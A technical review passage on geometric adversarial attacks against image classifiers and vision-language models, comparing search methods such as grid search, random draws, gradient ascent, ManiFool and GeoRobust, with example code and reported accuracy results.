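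Sun, Li and Lin use $\epsilon=0.3$ on MNIST. This limits pure rotations to 17.5 degrees, but it also lets the attacker enlarge the digit by 43%, shrink it to 77% of its size, or stretch it along one axis while shrinking it along the other. If the coordinates run from −1 to 1, as in Jaderberg and colleagues' paper, the largest shift is 4.2 pixels. Neither this attack space nor the standard one of 30 degrees and 3 pixels contains the other, so accuracies measured under the two are not comparable.

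On CIFAR-10 they set $\epsilon=1$, a very loose limit that permits a quarter turn and a mirror image. It even permits $w_{11}=w_{22}=-1$ with every other entry at zero, which makes every output pixel draw from the centre of the original and produces a single flat colour that no classifier could label correctly. They control the strength of the attack through the number of gradient steps, so it may stop long before such extremes, but the limit alone doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies. Barbany Mayor's approach sets separate limits on rotation, shift, shear and scaling, which makes it easier to check whether the label still applies.

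Adding parameters also makes a grid search much slower, but computing the gradient still takes one forward and one backward pass. Trying just five values for each of three further parameters would raise the 775 transforms in the grid of Engstrom and colleagues to 96,875. Sun, Li and Lin add a separate small displacement for every pixel to the affine grid. The attacker then has 2,054 numbers to choose for a CIFAR-10 picture, which is too many for a grid search.

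## Searching for the worst transform: gradient ascent, random draws, grids and global optimisation

With only three numbers to choose, an attacker can search in several ways. The usual aim is to find the angle and shifts in the attack space $S$ that give the highest loss:

$$t^*=\arg\max_{t\in S}\ \mathcal L\big(T(x;t),y\big).$$

Gradient ascent starts from a random transform and follows the gradient of the loss uphill. Random draws and grid search compare the loss at a list of points, so they need no gradient. Manitest and ManiFool search for the smallest transform that changes the classifier's answer. GeoRobust divides the space of allowed transforms into smaller and smaller boxes to narrow down where the worst transform in the whole space lies.

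### Gradient ascent

The attacker draws a random angle and two random shifts from the attack space, transforms the picture and computes the three slopes. Each parameter then moves a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, and the attacker repeats this from the new point. In the signed form that *Joint Adversarial Training* uses, one step is

$$t_k\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(t_k+\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial t_k},\ -m_k,\ m_k\Big),$$

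where $m_k$ is the limit on parameter $t_k$ and $\eta_k$ is its step size. Clipping returns any value outside the limits to the nearest limit. If a step takes the angle from 29.9 to 30.2 degrees, for example, clipping sets it to 30 and leaves the shifts alone. If the loss would keep rising beyond 30 degrees, the angle stays at the limit while the shifts go on moving.

The angle and the shifts need separate step sizes, as the example pixel in the previous section shows. It contributed 0.086 to the slope of the loss per degree and 0.52 per pixel of horizontal shift. Suppose these were the totals for the whole picture, and the attacker multiplied both by the same number to get the step. A step that shifted the picture by 0.3 pixels, a tenth of the limit, would then rotate it by only 0.05 degrees, a six-hundredth of the limit. If the attacker measured the angle in radians, the same multiplier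 would rotate the picture by 163 degrees, about 3,280 times as far. A radian is 57.3 degrees, so both the slope and the distance moved per unit of step are 57.3 times as large.

Signed steps avoid this problem because each parameter moves by its own fixed amount, however steep the slope. But the steps don't get shorter near a maximum, so the search can hop back and forth across it. To allow for this, the attacker can keep the best point visited instead of the last one.

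Engstrom and colleagues take 200 steps of 0.01 times the parameter range. For the angle, "range" could mean the limit of 30 degrees or the full width of 60. MadryLab's code release doesn't resolve this because its settings offer only random tries and a grid. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, say they follow Engstrom and colleagues in using steps of 0.3 degrees and 0.03 pixels, so the range is the limit. The same rule gives 0.24 pixels on ImageNet. If every step has its full length, 200 steps add up to 60 degrees and 6 pixels, which is enough to cross the full width of the attack space, so a poor result would come from gradients that lead to the wrong place rather than from too few steps.

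At every step, the attacker should apply the updated angle and shifts to the original picture. *Joint Adversarial Training* warns that repeatedly transforming an already transformed picture makes it blurry and distorted. For example, shifting a one-pixel-wide white line by half a pixel twice produces a line three pixels wide, with brightnesses of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, while a single shift of one pixel leaves the line sharp. Repeated transforms also lose any detail that leaves the frame, even if a later step moves that part of the picture back into view.

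The 200 steps take 200 forward and 200 backward passes through the network, and they must run in sequence because each starts where the last one ended. An attacker who can't see inside the model has to estimate the slopes from queries. At six queries per step, this takes 1,200, more than the whole grid of 775 transforms. Gradient ascent may also miss the highest loss, because the loss can have many peaks and the search climbs whichever one is uphill from its starting point. Restarting from another random point gives another chance to find it but takes another 200 steps.

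### Random draws

The worst-of-k attack draws $k$ random transforms from the attack space and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. Usually $k=10$, which takes ten forward passes. The draws are independent, so the attacker can submit all ten images together.

The chance of success depends on the share $p$ of the attack space that fools the classifier on a given picture. A single draw fails with probability $1-p$. The draws are independent, so all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

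$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

| Share of transforms that fool the model | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 775 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 54% |

Ten draws will therefore usually find common failures but often miss rare ones. If a fraction $p$ of the transforms fool the model, an attacker who stops at the first error needs $1/p$ draws on average, which is 5 for $p = 1/5$ and 50 for $p = 1/50$.

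The share $p$ differs from picture to picture, and the error rate over a whole test set depends on how it is spread. For $N$ pictures, the expected error rate is

$$1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k.$$

If a random transform has probability $p=0.2$ of fooling the classifier on each picture, ten draws fool it on 89% of pictures. If $p=0.4$ for half the pictures and $p=0$ for the rest, the average is still 0.2, but ten draws fool it on only 50%. Engstrom and colleagues measured how $p$ varies between pictures by counting the grid points that fool the classifier on each one. Few grid points did so for most pictures, but 20% or more did for a substantial minority. On MNIST, that minority was about a tenth of the digits that the network classified correctly without a transform.

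The attacker also needs a rule for comparing draws, because the transform with the highest loss may not cause an error even when another does. The code for *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which is partly taken from MadryLab's, ranks misclassified pictures above correctly classified ones, and ranks pictures with the same status by loss, with higher losses first. An attacker who sees only the predicted label can recognise an error, but can't tell which of two correctly classified pictures came closer to being misclassified.

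### Grid search

In Tramèr and Boneh's code, the values in Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 transforms are evenly spaced and include both limits. The 31 angles therefore span 60 degrees in steps of 2 degrees. The five shifts along each axis are 1.5 pixels apart on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet.

Including the limits in the grid is useful because the worst transforms are often there, and a random draw almost never lands exactly on a limit. In their 2017 workshop paper, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles and shifts that a grid search selected when they combined it with a pixel attack on a network trained with random rotations and shifts. Most, but not all, were at the extremes.

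Like random draws, a grid search needs only the classifier's outputs, and its queries can run in parallel. An attacker who only wants an error can stop at the first one, so only pictures that the classifier gets right throughout the grid need all 775 queries. Finding the highest loss on the grid takes 775 queries for every picture, or 7.75 million forward passes for the 10,000-picture CIFAR-10 test set.

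A grid search can miss errors that fall between grid points, and the widest gaps are between neighbouring translations. On CIFAR-10, the centre of a grid cell is 1 degree and 0.75 pixels along each axis from the nearest grid points. Rotating the image by 1 degree moves its edge by less than 0.3 pixels, while translating it by 0.75 pixels along both axes moves the whole image by 1.06 pixels.

The region that a grid misses can be large. Suppose a classifier fails at every horizontal shift between 0.2 and 1.3 pixels, whatever the angle and vertical shift, and nowhere else. That region covers 18% of the attack space but contains none of the 775 grid points. Ten random draws would find an error 87% of the time.

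A finer grid can reveal such gaps. Yang and colleagues tried 7,500 transforms in a subset of their experiments and found only minor reductions in accuracy, so they kept the grid of 775. This suggests that few pictures had failures hidden between the points, though it doesn't rule out such failures in other networks. The 2017 workshop paper had used a grid of 4,900 transforms on MNIST, with shifts one pixel apart and 100 angles.

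Other researchers use coarser grids, which can make a network look more robust than it is. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) uses the grid of 775 transforms and a smaller one of 135, with 15 angles spaced 4.3 degrees apart and 3 shifts along each axis spaced 3 pixels apart. The grid in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) has five values per parameter, or 125 transforms. It is coarser than the standard grid, with angles 15 degrees apart, but it covers a larger space because its shifts go up to 5 pixels.

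A software implementation can also change the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents an IBM library of attacks, describes a grid search that chooses one angle and one pair of shifts for a whole batch of pictures. A transform that fools the classifier on one picture may not fool it on another, so this attack is weaker than a separate search for each picture. Its measured strength also depends on the batch size, and with one picture per batch it is the ordinary grid search.

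### The three searches in code

The code below reuses the function `transform`, the pictures `x`, the labels `y` and the batch size `n` from the previous section. Gradient ascent returns the last point it reaches. Random draws and the grid share one function, which returns the candidate with the highest loss for each picture.

```python
from itertools import product

limits = torch.tensor([0.5236, 3.0, 3.0])  # 30 degrees, 3 pixels, 3 pixels

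def losses(t):                             # one row (angle, dx, dy) per picture
    out = model(transform(x, t[:, 0], t[:, 1], t[:, 2]))
    return F.cross_entropy(out, y, reduction="none")

def draw():
    return (2 * torch.rand(n, 3) - 1) * limits

def gradient_ascent(steps=200):
    t = draw()
    for _ in range(steps):
        t.requires_grad_()
        slopes, = torch.autograd.grad(losses(t).sum(), t)
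        t = t.detach() + 0.01 * limits * slopes.sign()
        t = torch.clamp(t, -limits, limits)
    return t

@torch.no_grad()
def worst_of(candidates):
    scores = torch.stack([losses(t) for t in candidates])
    return torch.stack(candidates)[scores.argmax(0), torch.arange(n)]

random_10 = worst_of([draw() for _ in range(10)])

axes = [torch.linspace(-m, m, g).tolist()
        for m, g in zip(limits.tolist(), [31, 5, 5])]
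grid_775 = worst_of([torch.tensor(t).expand(n, 3) for t in product(*axes)])
```

### Manitest: the smallest transform that changes the answer

Manitest searches for the shortest path from an image to a version that the classifier labels differently. Its measure of length has to cover both rotations and shifts. Straight-line pixel distance would be a poor choice because it can't always tell a small shift from a large one. A white stroke two pixels wide no longer overlaps its old position after sliding sideways by 2 pixels, so sliding it by 10 gives the same pixel distance.

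Fawzi and Frossard instead add up the small changes along the path, so the distance keeps growing as the stroke moves. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters, the picture changes by

$$\sqrt{\delta^\top G\,\delta},\qquad G_{jk}=\sum_i\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial t_j}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial t_k},$$

where $x'_i$ is the brightness of output pixel $i$, as before. The matrix $G$ converts degrees and pixels into a common unit, the amount of change in this particular picture. The score is the length of the shortest path divided by the size of the picture as a vector.

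The fast marching method finds that path on a grid of transforms. Fawzi and Frossard space the grid points half a pixel apart for shifts and 9 degrees apart for rotation. The procedure is:

1. Give the unaltered picture a distance of zero and every other grid point a distance of infinity.
2. Take the unvisited point with the smallest distance, fix that distance and query the classifier there.
3. If the answer has changed, stop and return the distance.
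4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring points and go back to step 2.

This method closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route on a road map, except that its paths don't have to follow the grid lines. When it updates a point, it also considers paths that cross between two neighbours whose distances are already fixed. It visits points in order of increasing distance, so the first one that changes the classifier's answer is the nearest on the grid, if the computed distances are accurate. Fawzi and Frossard acknowledge that the distances may be inaccurate when the picture changes much faster in some directions than in others, but they found them accurate in practice if the grid was fine enough.

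Manitest needs only the classifier's labels, because $G$ depends on the picture and not on the network. Its running time grows in proportion to $N\log N$, where $N$ is the number of points visited. It also grows exponentially with the number of parameters, although Fawzi and Frossard consider this acceptable for up to six parameters.

### ManiFool: gradient steps towards the same goal

*Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) replaces the grid with gradient steps. Its algorithm, ManiFool, starts from the unaltered image. Let $f$ be the network's score for the original label minus its score for some other label. The network can't switch to the other label until $f$ falls to zero, so each step is meant to lower $f$.

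The gradient of $f$ with respect to the pixels usually points to a picture that no rotation or shift could produce. ManiFool therefore projects it onto the changes that the transforms allow. Let $J$ be a matrix with one column per parameter, containing the derivative of every pixel with respect to that parameter. The direction of the step is

$$u=-(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top\nabla f.$$

The product $J^\top\nabla f$ is the chain-rule sum from the previous section, and $J^\top J$ is the matrix $G$ from Manitest. Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ removes the problem with units. If the attacker switches from degrees to radians, the slope grows by a factor of 57.3 and the corresponding diagonal entry of $G$ by 57.3 squared, so $u$ still describes the same rotation.

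The set of transformed pictures is curved, so a straight step in this direction would still land slightly outside it. ManiFool therefore uses a matrix exponential to turn $u$ into an actual transform, which it applies to the current picture. As written, the algorithm transforms a picture that has already been transformed, which *Joint Adversarial Training* warns against. ManiFool chooses the length of each step to lower $f$ as much as possible and adds a fraction of the previous step as momentum, which makes it less likely to get stuck at a local minimum. The search stops when the label changes. To save time, ManiFool repeats it only for the most probable other labels, then returns the smallest transform found.

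Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on a small convolutional network using 1,000 MNIST digits. They computed all distances with the same approximation and used no graphics processor. A lower score means the method found a smaller transform that changes the network's prediction.

| Transforms allowed | ManiFool score | ManiFool time | Manitest score | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
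| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Rotation and shifts | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Scaling and shifts | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Rotation, scaling and shifts | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

With rotation and shifts, ManiFool was nearly seven times as fast, and its transforms were about 5% larger on average. For shifts alone it saved almost no time, and its transforms were 9% larger.

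Engstrom and colleagues object that ManiFool depends on gradients and may therefore miss the true minimum by an unknown amount. The comparison gives an estimate of that amount, but only for one small network on MNIST. The average gap was 5%, but the gap could be much larger on individual digits. Engstrom and colleagues also object that these distances are harder to interpret than limits in degrees and pixels. A developer can't tell from a score of 1.40 how far a camera can tilt before the classifier fails.

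### GeoRobust: dividing the whole attack space

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which covers the whole attack space, as a grid does, but concentrates its search on promising regions. It minimises the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means the network has misclassified the image. GeoRobust needs these scores but not the gradient.

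GeoRobust first rescales the attack space to a unit cube centred on the unaltered picture. It then queries two points along each axis, one third of the cube's width on either side of the centre, which is ±20 degrees or ±2 pixels in the standard attack space. It cuts the cube into thirds along the axis that gave the lowest margin, then cuts only the middle piece along each remaining axis in turn. After three cuts there are seven boxes, each with a query at its centre. Points with low margins end up in the larger boxes, which leaves more room to explore around them. Cutting into thirds also saves queries because the old centre remains the centre of the middle box.

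The attacker must next decide which boxes to divide further. This would be easy if the attacker knew the Lipschitz constant $K$, the fastest rate at which the margin can change as the parameters change. The margin anywhere in a box with half-width $\sigma$ and margin $\ell$ at its centre is at least $\ell-K\sigma$, so the attacker would divide the box with the lowest bound. But computing the exact constant for a neural network is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for large networks.

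GeoRobust avoids the problem with a rule from DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993. The rule selects every box that has the lowest $\ell-K\sigma$ for at least one positive value of $K$. The table applies the rule to four invented boxes.

| Box | Half-width | Margin at the centre | Values of $K$ for which it is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3.0 | above 4.5 |
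| B | 1/2 | 3.6 | none |
| C | 1/6 | 1.5 | 2.7 to 4.5 |
| D | 1/18 | 1.2 | below 2.7 |

The rule selects A, C and D. It rejects B because A has the same size and a lower margin. If C had a margin of 2.0, the rule would reject it as well, because $K$ would have to be at least 7.2 for C to beat D but at most 3 for C to beat A. Large values of $K$ favour big boxes that the search has barely explored, and small values favour boxes near the best result so far. A further condition rejects boxes whose possible improvement is negligible, which stops the search from using its queries on tiny boxes around the current best point.

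DIRECT is designed to keep the number of queries low, but a graphics processor can evaluate many pictures in almost the same time as one. Wang and colleagues therefore relax the rule so that GeoRobust can divide several boxes of the same size in one round. This uses more queries but usually takes fewer rounds.

Each round divides at least one of the largest remaining boxes, so no region can go unexplored forever. If the margin is a continuous function of the parameters, GeoRobust therefore gets as close as desired to the worst transform after enough queries. Wang and colleagues prove that bilinear sampling doesn't break this condition, because its slopes are bounded. After $T$ rounds with $n$ parameters, the best margin found is within

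$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}$$

of the true minimum, where $K$ refers to the rescaled space. With three parameters, halving this gap can take eight times as many rounds. With four, it can take sixteen times as many.

The maximum number of queries also grows exponentially. If GeoRobust may cut each of $n$ axes into thirds up to $D$ times, it can make up to $3^{nD}$ queries, which amounts to a full grid search. For rotation and two shifts, a depth of 3 allows 19,683 queries, with final boxes 2.2 degrees and 0.22 pixels wide. A depth of 5 allows 14.3 million, and adding scaling as a fourth parameter raises that to 3.5 billion. In practice, the user limits the number of rounds or queries, and the search stops much earlier, before the guarantee applies.

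With such limits, GeoRobust took an average of 4.5 seconds per ImageNet picture for rotation, two shifts and scaling together, and 2.4 seconds for a single parameter, using a ResNet-50 network and one graphics card. Wang and colleagues also compared it with other searches on this network, allowing rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10% either way. Grid search and GeoRobust both gave an accuracy of 46%, although GeoRobust's figure relies on an estimated lower bound for the margin. Random draws gave 49%. For rotation alone, all three gave 58%, so random draws did worse only when there were more parameters to search.

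*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* describes H²V, a newer global search that follows a Hilbert curve, a line that winds through the whole attack space. A single number, the position along the curve, specifies the angle and both shifts. H²V repeatedly estimates how fast the result can change along the curve and uses this to decide where to search next. In theory, this kind of search can settle on a local minimum and wrongly report that a network is robust.

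## Attack experiments on ordinarily trained networks

Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that recent image classifiers still change their answers when someone rotates or shifts a picture slightly. So do vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. These tests either search over shifts alone or try a few fixed transforms, so the most detailed evidence on an attacker who can rotate and shift at the same time comes from attacks on older classifiers by Engstrom and colleagues (2019) and Wang and colleagues (2023).

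### Recent vision models

The shift test in *Alias-Free ViT* comes closest to a full attack. It moves each ImageNet photo by every combination of up to 6 whole pixels horizontally and vertically, 169 shifts in all. The networks tested are XCiTs, a type of vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of square patches. Accuracy fell from 82.0% on unaltered photos to 70.9% under the worst shift for XCiT-Small, and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller XCiT-Nano.

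The largest of these shifts is under 3% of the photo's width. Pixels that leave the frame re-enter on the opposite side, so the photo loses no content, though the wrapping can leave a seam. A grid of half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 71.3% and 52.9%.

The type of shift also affects how the networks rank. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, lost the most accuracy of the networks compared when the shift pushed part of the photo out of view, as a moving camera would. But under shifts of up to one pixel, it did better than the ordinary XCiT-Small and two other transformers, Swin and CvT.

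Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models with eight horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels, again with wrapping, and with rotations of 30 degrees in each direction. They enlarged the frame after each rotation so that nothing was cut off. The questions came from NaturalBench, a set of 7,600 questions about photos, with short answers such as "yes" or "no". For the two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, they used the first 560 images. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed.

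| Model | Average shift | At least one of 8 shifts | Average rotation | At least one of 2 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 | 14 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 | 7 | 14 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 16 | 27 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5 | 14 | 12 | 21 |

Both commercial models are now several generations old, so their successors may do better.

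Rotating or shifting an image can change many of a model's answers while barely lowering its average accuracy, partly because some wrong answers become correct. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) counted changes in both directions for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on about 3,500 multiple-choice questions. In 6,986 trials with a rotated image, 390 correct answers became wrong and 262 wrong answers became correct, so average accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Yet at least one of the two rotations changed the answer on 16.6% of images. With shifts, average accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, but at least one of the eight shifts changed the answer on 16.8% of images.

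Rotating an image can also change the true answer to some questions about it. Rosenfeld and colleagues give the example of whether a squirrel is climbing up. They used a language model to separate such questions from the rest, then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, but a considerable number of the others changed too. The rotation figures in the table cover both kinds of question, so they overstate the number of unjustified changes.

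Much of the instability occurs where the model has low confidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all NaturalBench questions correctly, but 88% of those whose answer stayed the same under every visual change in the study. On SeedBench, at least one shift changed the answer to 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole, which are closer to ordinary classification. Low confidence does not explain every case. When one picture was shifted by two pixels, the model's answer to whether it showed two monarch butterflies changed from "yes" to "no". Across other small shifts of the same picture, the probability of "yes" made large jumps rather than staying near 0.5.

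Ordinary photos may be an easy case for these models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two pictures showed the same object after a rotation or change of scale. Accuracy was nearly perfect on photos and art but dropped sharply on symbols and sketches, especially for rotations.

There is less evidence on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) tests CLIP on ImageNet, but it measures average accuracy over eight orientations 45 degrees apart, and all but the upright one are outside the usual 30-degree limit.

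### Comparing the attacks

Engstrom and colleagues compared the search methods on ordinary classifiers, using a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and the 50-layer ResNet-50 for ImageNet. A ResNet is a convolutional network with connections that skip over layers, which makes deep networks easier to train. The attacks used the standard limits of 30 degrees for rotation and about 10% of the image size for translation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

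| Dataset | Unaltered | One random transform | Gradient ascent | Worst of 10 random | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.31 | 94.23 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.62 | 60.93 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet | 75.96 | 63.39 | 63.12 | 47.83 | 31.42 |

The grid was by far the strongest attack. It caused errors on 97% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks classified correctly when unaltered, 74% of such pictures in MNIST and 59% in ImageNet.

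On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient ascent did about as well as one random draw. Gradient ascent starts from a random draw, so the steps added practically nothing to its success rate. On MNIST, the steps lowered accuracy from 94% to 80%, but ten random draws, which need far less computation, lowered it to 73%.

Ten draws produced 81% of the grid's reduction in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 63% on ImageNet and 35% on MNIST. Gradient ascent produced between 27% and 33% of the grid's reduction on all three datasets.

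Engstrom and colleagues ran the same comparison on ten more networks, including some trained without random cropping, with random rotations and shifts, or against pixel perturbations. On all 13, the grid was the strongest attack, followed by ten random draws and then gradient ascent. For one ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, accuracy was 66.05% after gradient ascent, higher than the 65.96% on unaltered photos.

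They attribute the failure of gradient ascent to a loss surface with many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions. But they tested only one version of the method, with one step size and a random starting point. An attacker could draw ten random transforms, start gradient ascent from the one with the highest loss, and keep the highest-loss point found. This would do at least as well as the ten draws alone. The experiments show that gradient ascent from a random start is a poor test of robustness, but they don't show that gradients are useless in a combined search.

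The results for ten draws also reflect how unevenly the errors are spread between pictures. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same chance of fooling the network under a random transform, ten draws would leave an accuracy of 0.7%, but the actual accuracy was 20%. On ImageNet, equal chances would leave 1%, and the actual accuracy was 48%.

### Rotation and translation separately

Engstrom and colleagues also tested attacks that used only shifts or only rotations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the worst cases taken from a grid.

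| Dataset | One random shift | Worst shift | One random rotation | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.61 | 89.80 | 95.68 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.54 | 66.17 | 75.36 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| ImageNet | 73.24 | 60.42 | 67.90 | 44.98 | 31.42 |

Rotation did more damage than translation on all three datasets, but the difference depends partly on the limits set for each. At the edge of a picture, a 30-degree rotation moves pixels further than the largest translation allowed. The two did almost equal damage in the ResNet-50 test by Wang and colleagues, which limited rotations to 20 degrees. Grid searches there lowered accuracy from 74% on unaltered photos to 58% with rotation alone and 59% with translation alone.

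On MNIST, combining shifts and rotations caused far more errors than using either alone. The worst shift caused errors on about 10% of digits and the worst rotation on 29%, so at most 39% failed under one or the other. The combined attack caused errors on 74%. At least 35% of the digits therefore withstood every shift and every rotation on the separate grids but failed under the combined attack, and a test that varies one parameter at a time would miss these failures.

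On ImageNet, the effects of shifts and rotations look more additive. The worst shift lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, the worst rotation by 31 and the worst combination of the two by 45.

### Lost content, borders and random cropping

For the black-canvas test, which keeps the whole picture in view, Engstrom and colleagues trained new networks on pictures with the canvas added. They also trained networks without random cropping. Random cropping, a routine step for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, cuts a randomly placed window from each training picture, so ordinary training already exposes the network to some shifts.

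| Network | Unaltered | One random transform | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 66.2 | 24.7 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.8 | 70.2 | 83.4 | 12.4 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, no random crops | 90.3 | 54.6 | 46.1 | 18.3 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.6 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
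| ImageNet, no random crops | 70.8 | 59.1 | 45.2 | 34.2 | 16.5 |

On CIFAR-10, using a larger canvas to keep the whole picture in view barely helped against the combined attack. It helped more against shifts alone, which lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points with the canvas and by 26 without it. Lost content may therefore explain much of the damage from shifts on these small pictures, but it can't explain the damage from rotations, which was greater with the canvas.

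On ImageNet, the canvas made every kind of attack more effective. The reason is unclear, partly because each network was trained on its own kind of picture, so the comparison can't separate the effect of keeping the content from the effect of training on a canvas.

Random cropping nearly doubled worst-case accuracy on ImageNet, from 16.5% to 31.4%, so part of the ordinary ImageNet network's robustness comes from a routine training step. On CIFAR-10, cropping raised accuracy under the worst shift from 46% to 66%, but the combined attack reduced both networks' accuracy to almost zero. The most vulnerable ImageNet network had the black canvas and no random cropping, and its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 3.4%.

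To test whether black borders caused the drop in accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under a random transform from 60.8% to 66.4%, but lowered accuracy under the worst transform on the grid from 8.1% to 5.4%.

The 8.1% conflicts with the 2.8% in the main results for what appears to be the same network and attack, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The gap between the two kinds of border is smaller than this discrepancy, so the gap is only weak evidence that either kind is worse. But in every case the attack left less than a tenth of the images correctly classified, so black borders can't be the main cause of the errors.

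### Eighteen ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of networks in 2023, running GeoRobust on 18 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used the same limits as in their ResNet-50 test, which were 20 degrees of rotation, 22.4 pixels of translation along each axis and 10% scaling. Nearly all the reported accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a sample of 500 photos. With that many photos, an accuracy near 50% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

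The table leaves out one network that its developers trained against pixel perturbations. Parameters here are the network's internal weights. The 16 or 32 after a transformer's name is its patch width in pixels.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 | 64.4 | 10.6 |
| ResNet50 | 26 | 78.4 | 54.0 |
| ResNet101 | 45 | 80.0 | 54.2 |
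| ResNet152 | 60 | 79.4 | 53.8 |
| WideResNet50 | 69 | 81.6 | 49.4 |
| Inception v3 | 24 | 73.6 | 28.2 |
| Inception v4 | 43 | 78.4 | 40.2 |
| ViT-32 | 88 | 75.6 | 23.4 |
| ViT-16 | 86 | 81.4 | 41.2 |
| Large ViT-16 | 300 | 83.4 | 49.2 |
| BEiT-16 | 65 | 83.8 | 56.4 |
| Large BEiT-16 | 230 | 85.6 | 65.6 |
| gMLP | 19 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Mixer | 60 | 72.2 | 27.2 |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2 | 34.6 |
| XCiT | 84 | 76.8 | 40.4 |
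| PiT | 74 | 79.4 | 36.6 |

The attack lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on every network, and by 54 on ResNet34. The true worst-case accuracies may be lower, because GeoRobust stopped after at most about 3,000 queries per photo. GeoRobust also estimates how low the accuracy could go. For Swin, that estimate was 13.2%, compared with 34.6% under the attack.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of Engstrom and colleagues, whose attack allowed larger rotations but no scaling. Scaling probably accounts for only a small part of the drop in accuracy. In the separate test on ResNet-50, grid search reduced accuracy to 49% with rotation and shifts, and to 46% with scaling added. All the accuracies in that test are whole percentages, which suggests that it used 100 photos, so the difference may be only three photos.

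Wang and colleagues concluded that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust, but their table gives this limited support. Across the 17 networks above, the correlation between the number of parameters and accuracy under attack is 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Without the two largest networks, it falls to 0.07.

Size seems to help within two families. The large versions of ViT-16 and BEiT-16 kept 8 and 9 percentage points more accuracy under attack than the smaller versions. But other differences matter more. ViT-16 and ViT-32 have almost the same number of parameters, yet ViT-16, which uses smaller patches, scored 41.2% under attack and ViT-32 scored 23.4%. BEiT-16, which is first trained to predict hidden parts of images, scored 56.4% with fewer parameters than either.

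The ResNets are also poor evidence for the claim. Accuracy under attack jumps from 10.6% to 54.0% between ResNet34 and ResNet50, although the larger network has only 4 million more parameters. It then stays at about 54% for ResNet101 and ResNet152. ResNet34's low score may be due more to its training than to its size, because its accuracy on unaltered photos is also unusually low.

The results only partly support a second conclusion, that adding layers improves robustness more than widening them. WideResNet50 scored 49.4% and the two deeper networks about 54%, but the ordinary ResNet50 also scored 54.0%, so the extra layers brought no measurable gain. The wide network's deficit is small enough that the choice of photos could explain part of it.

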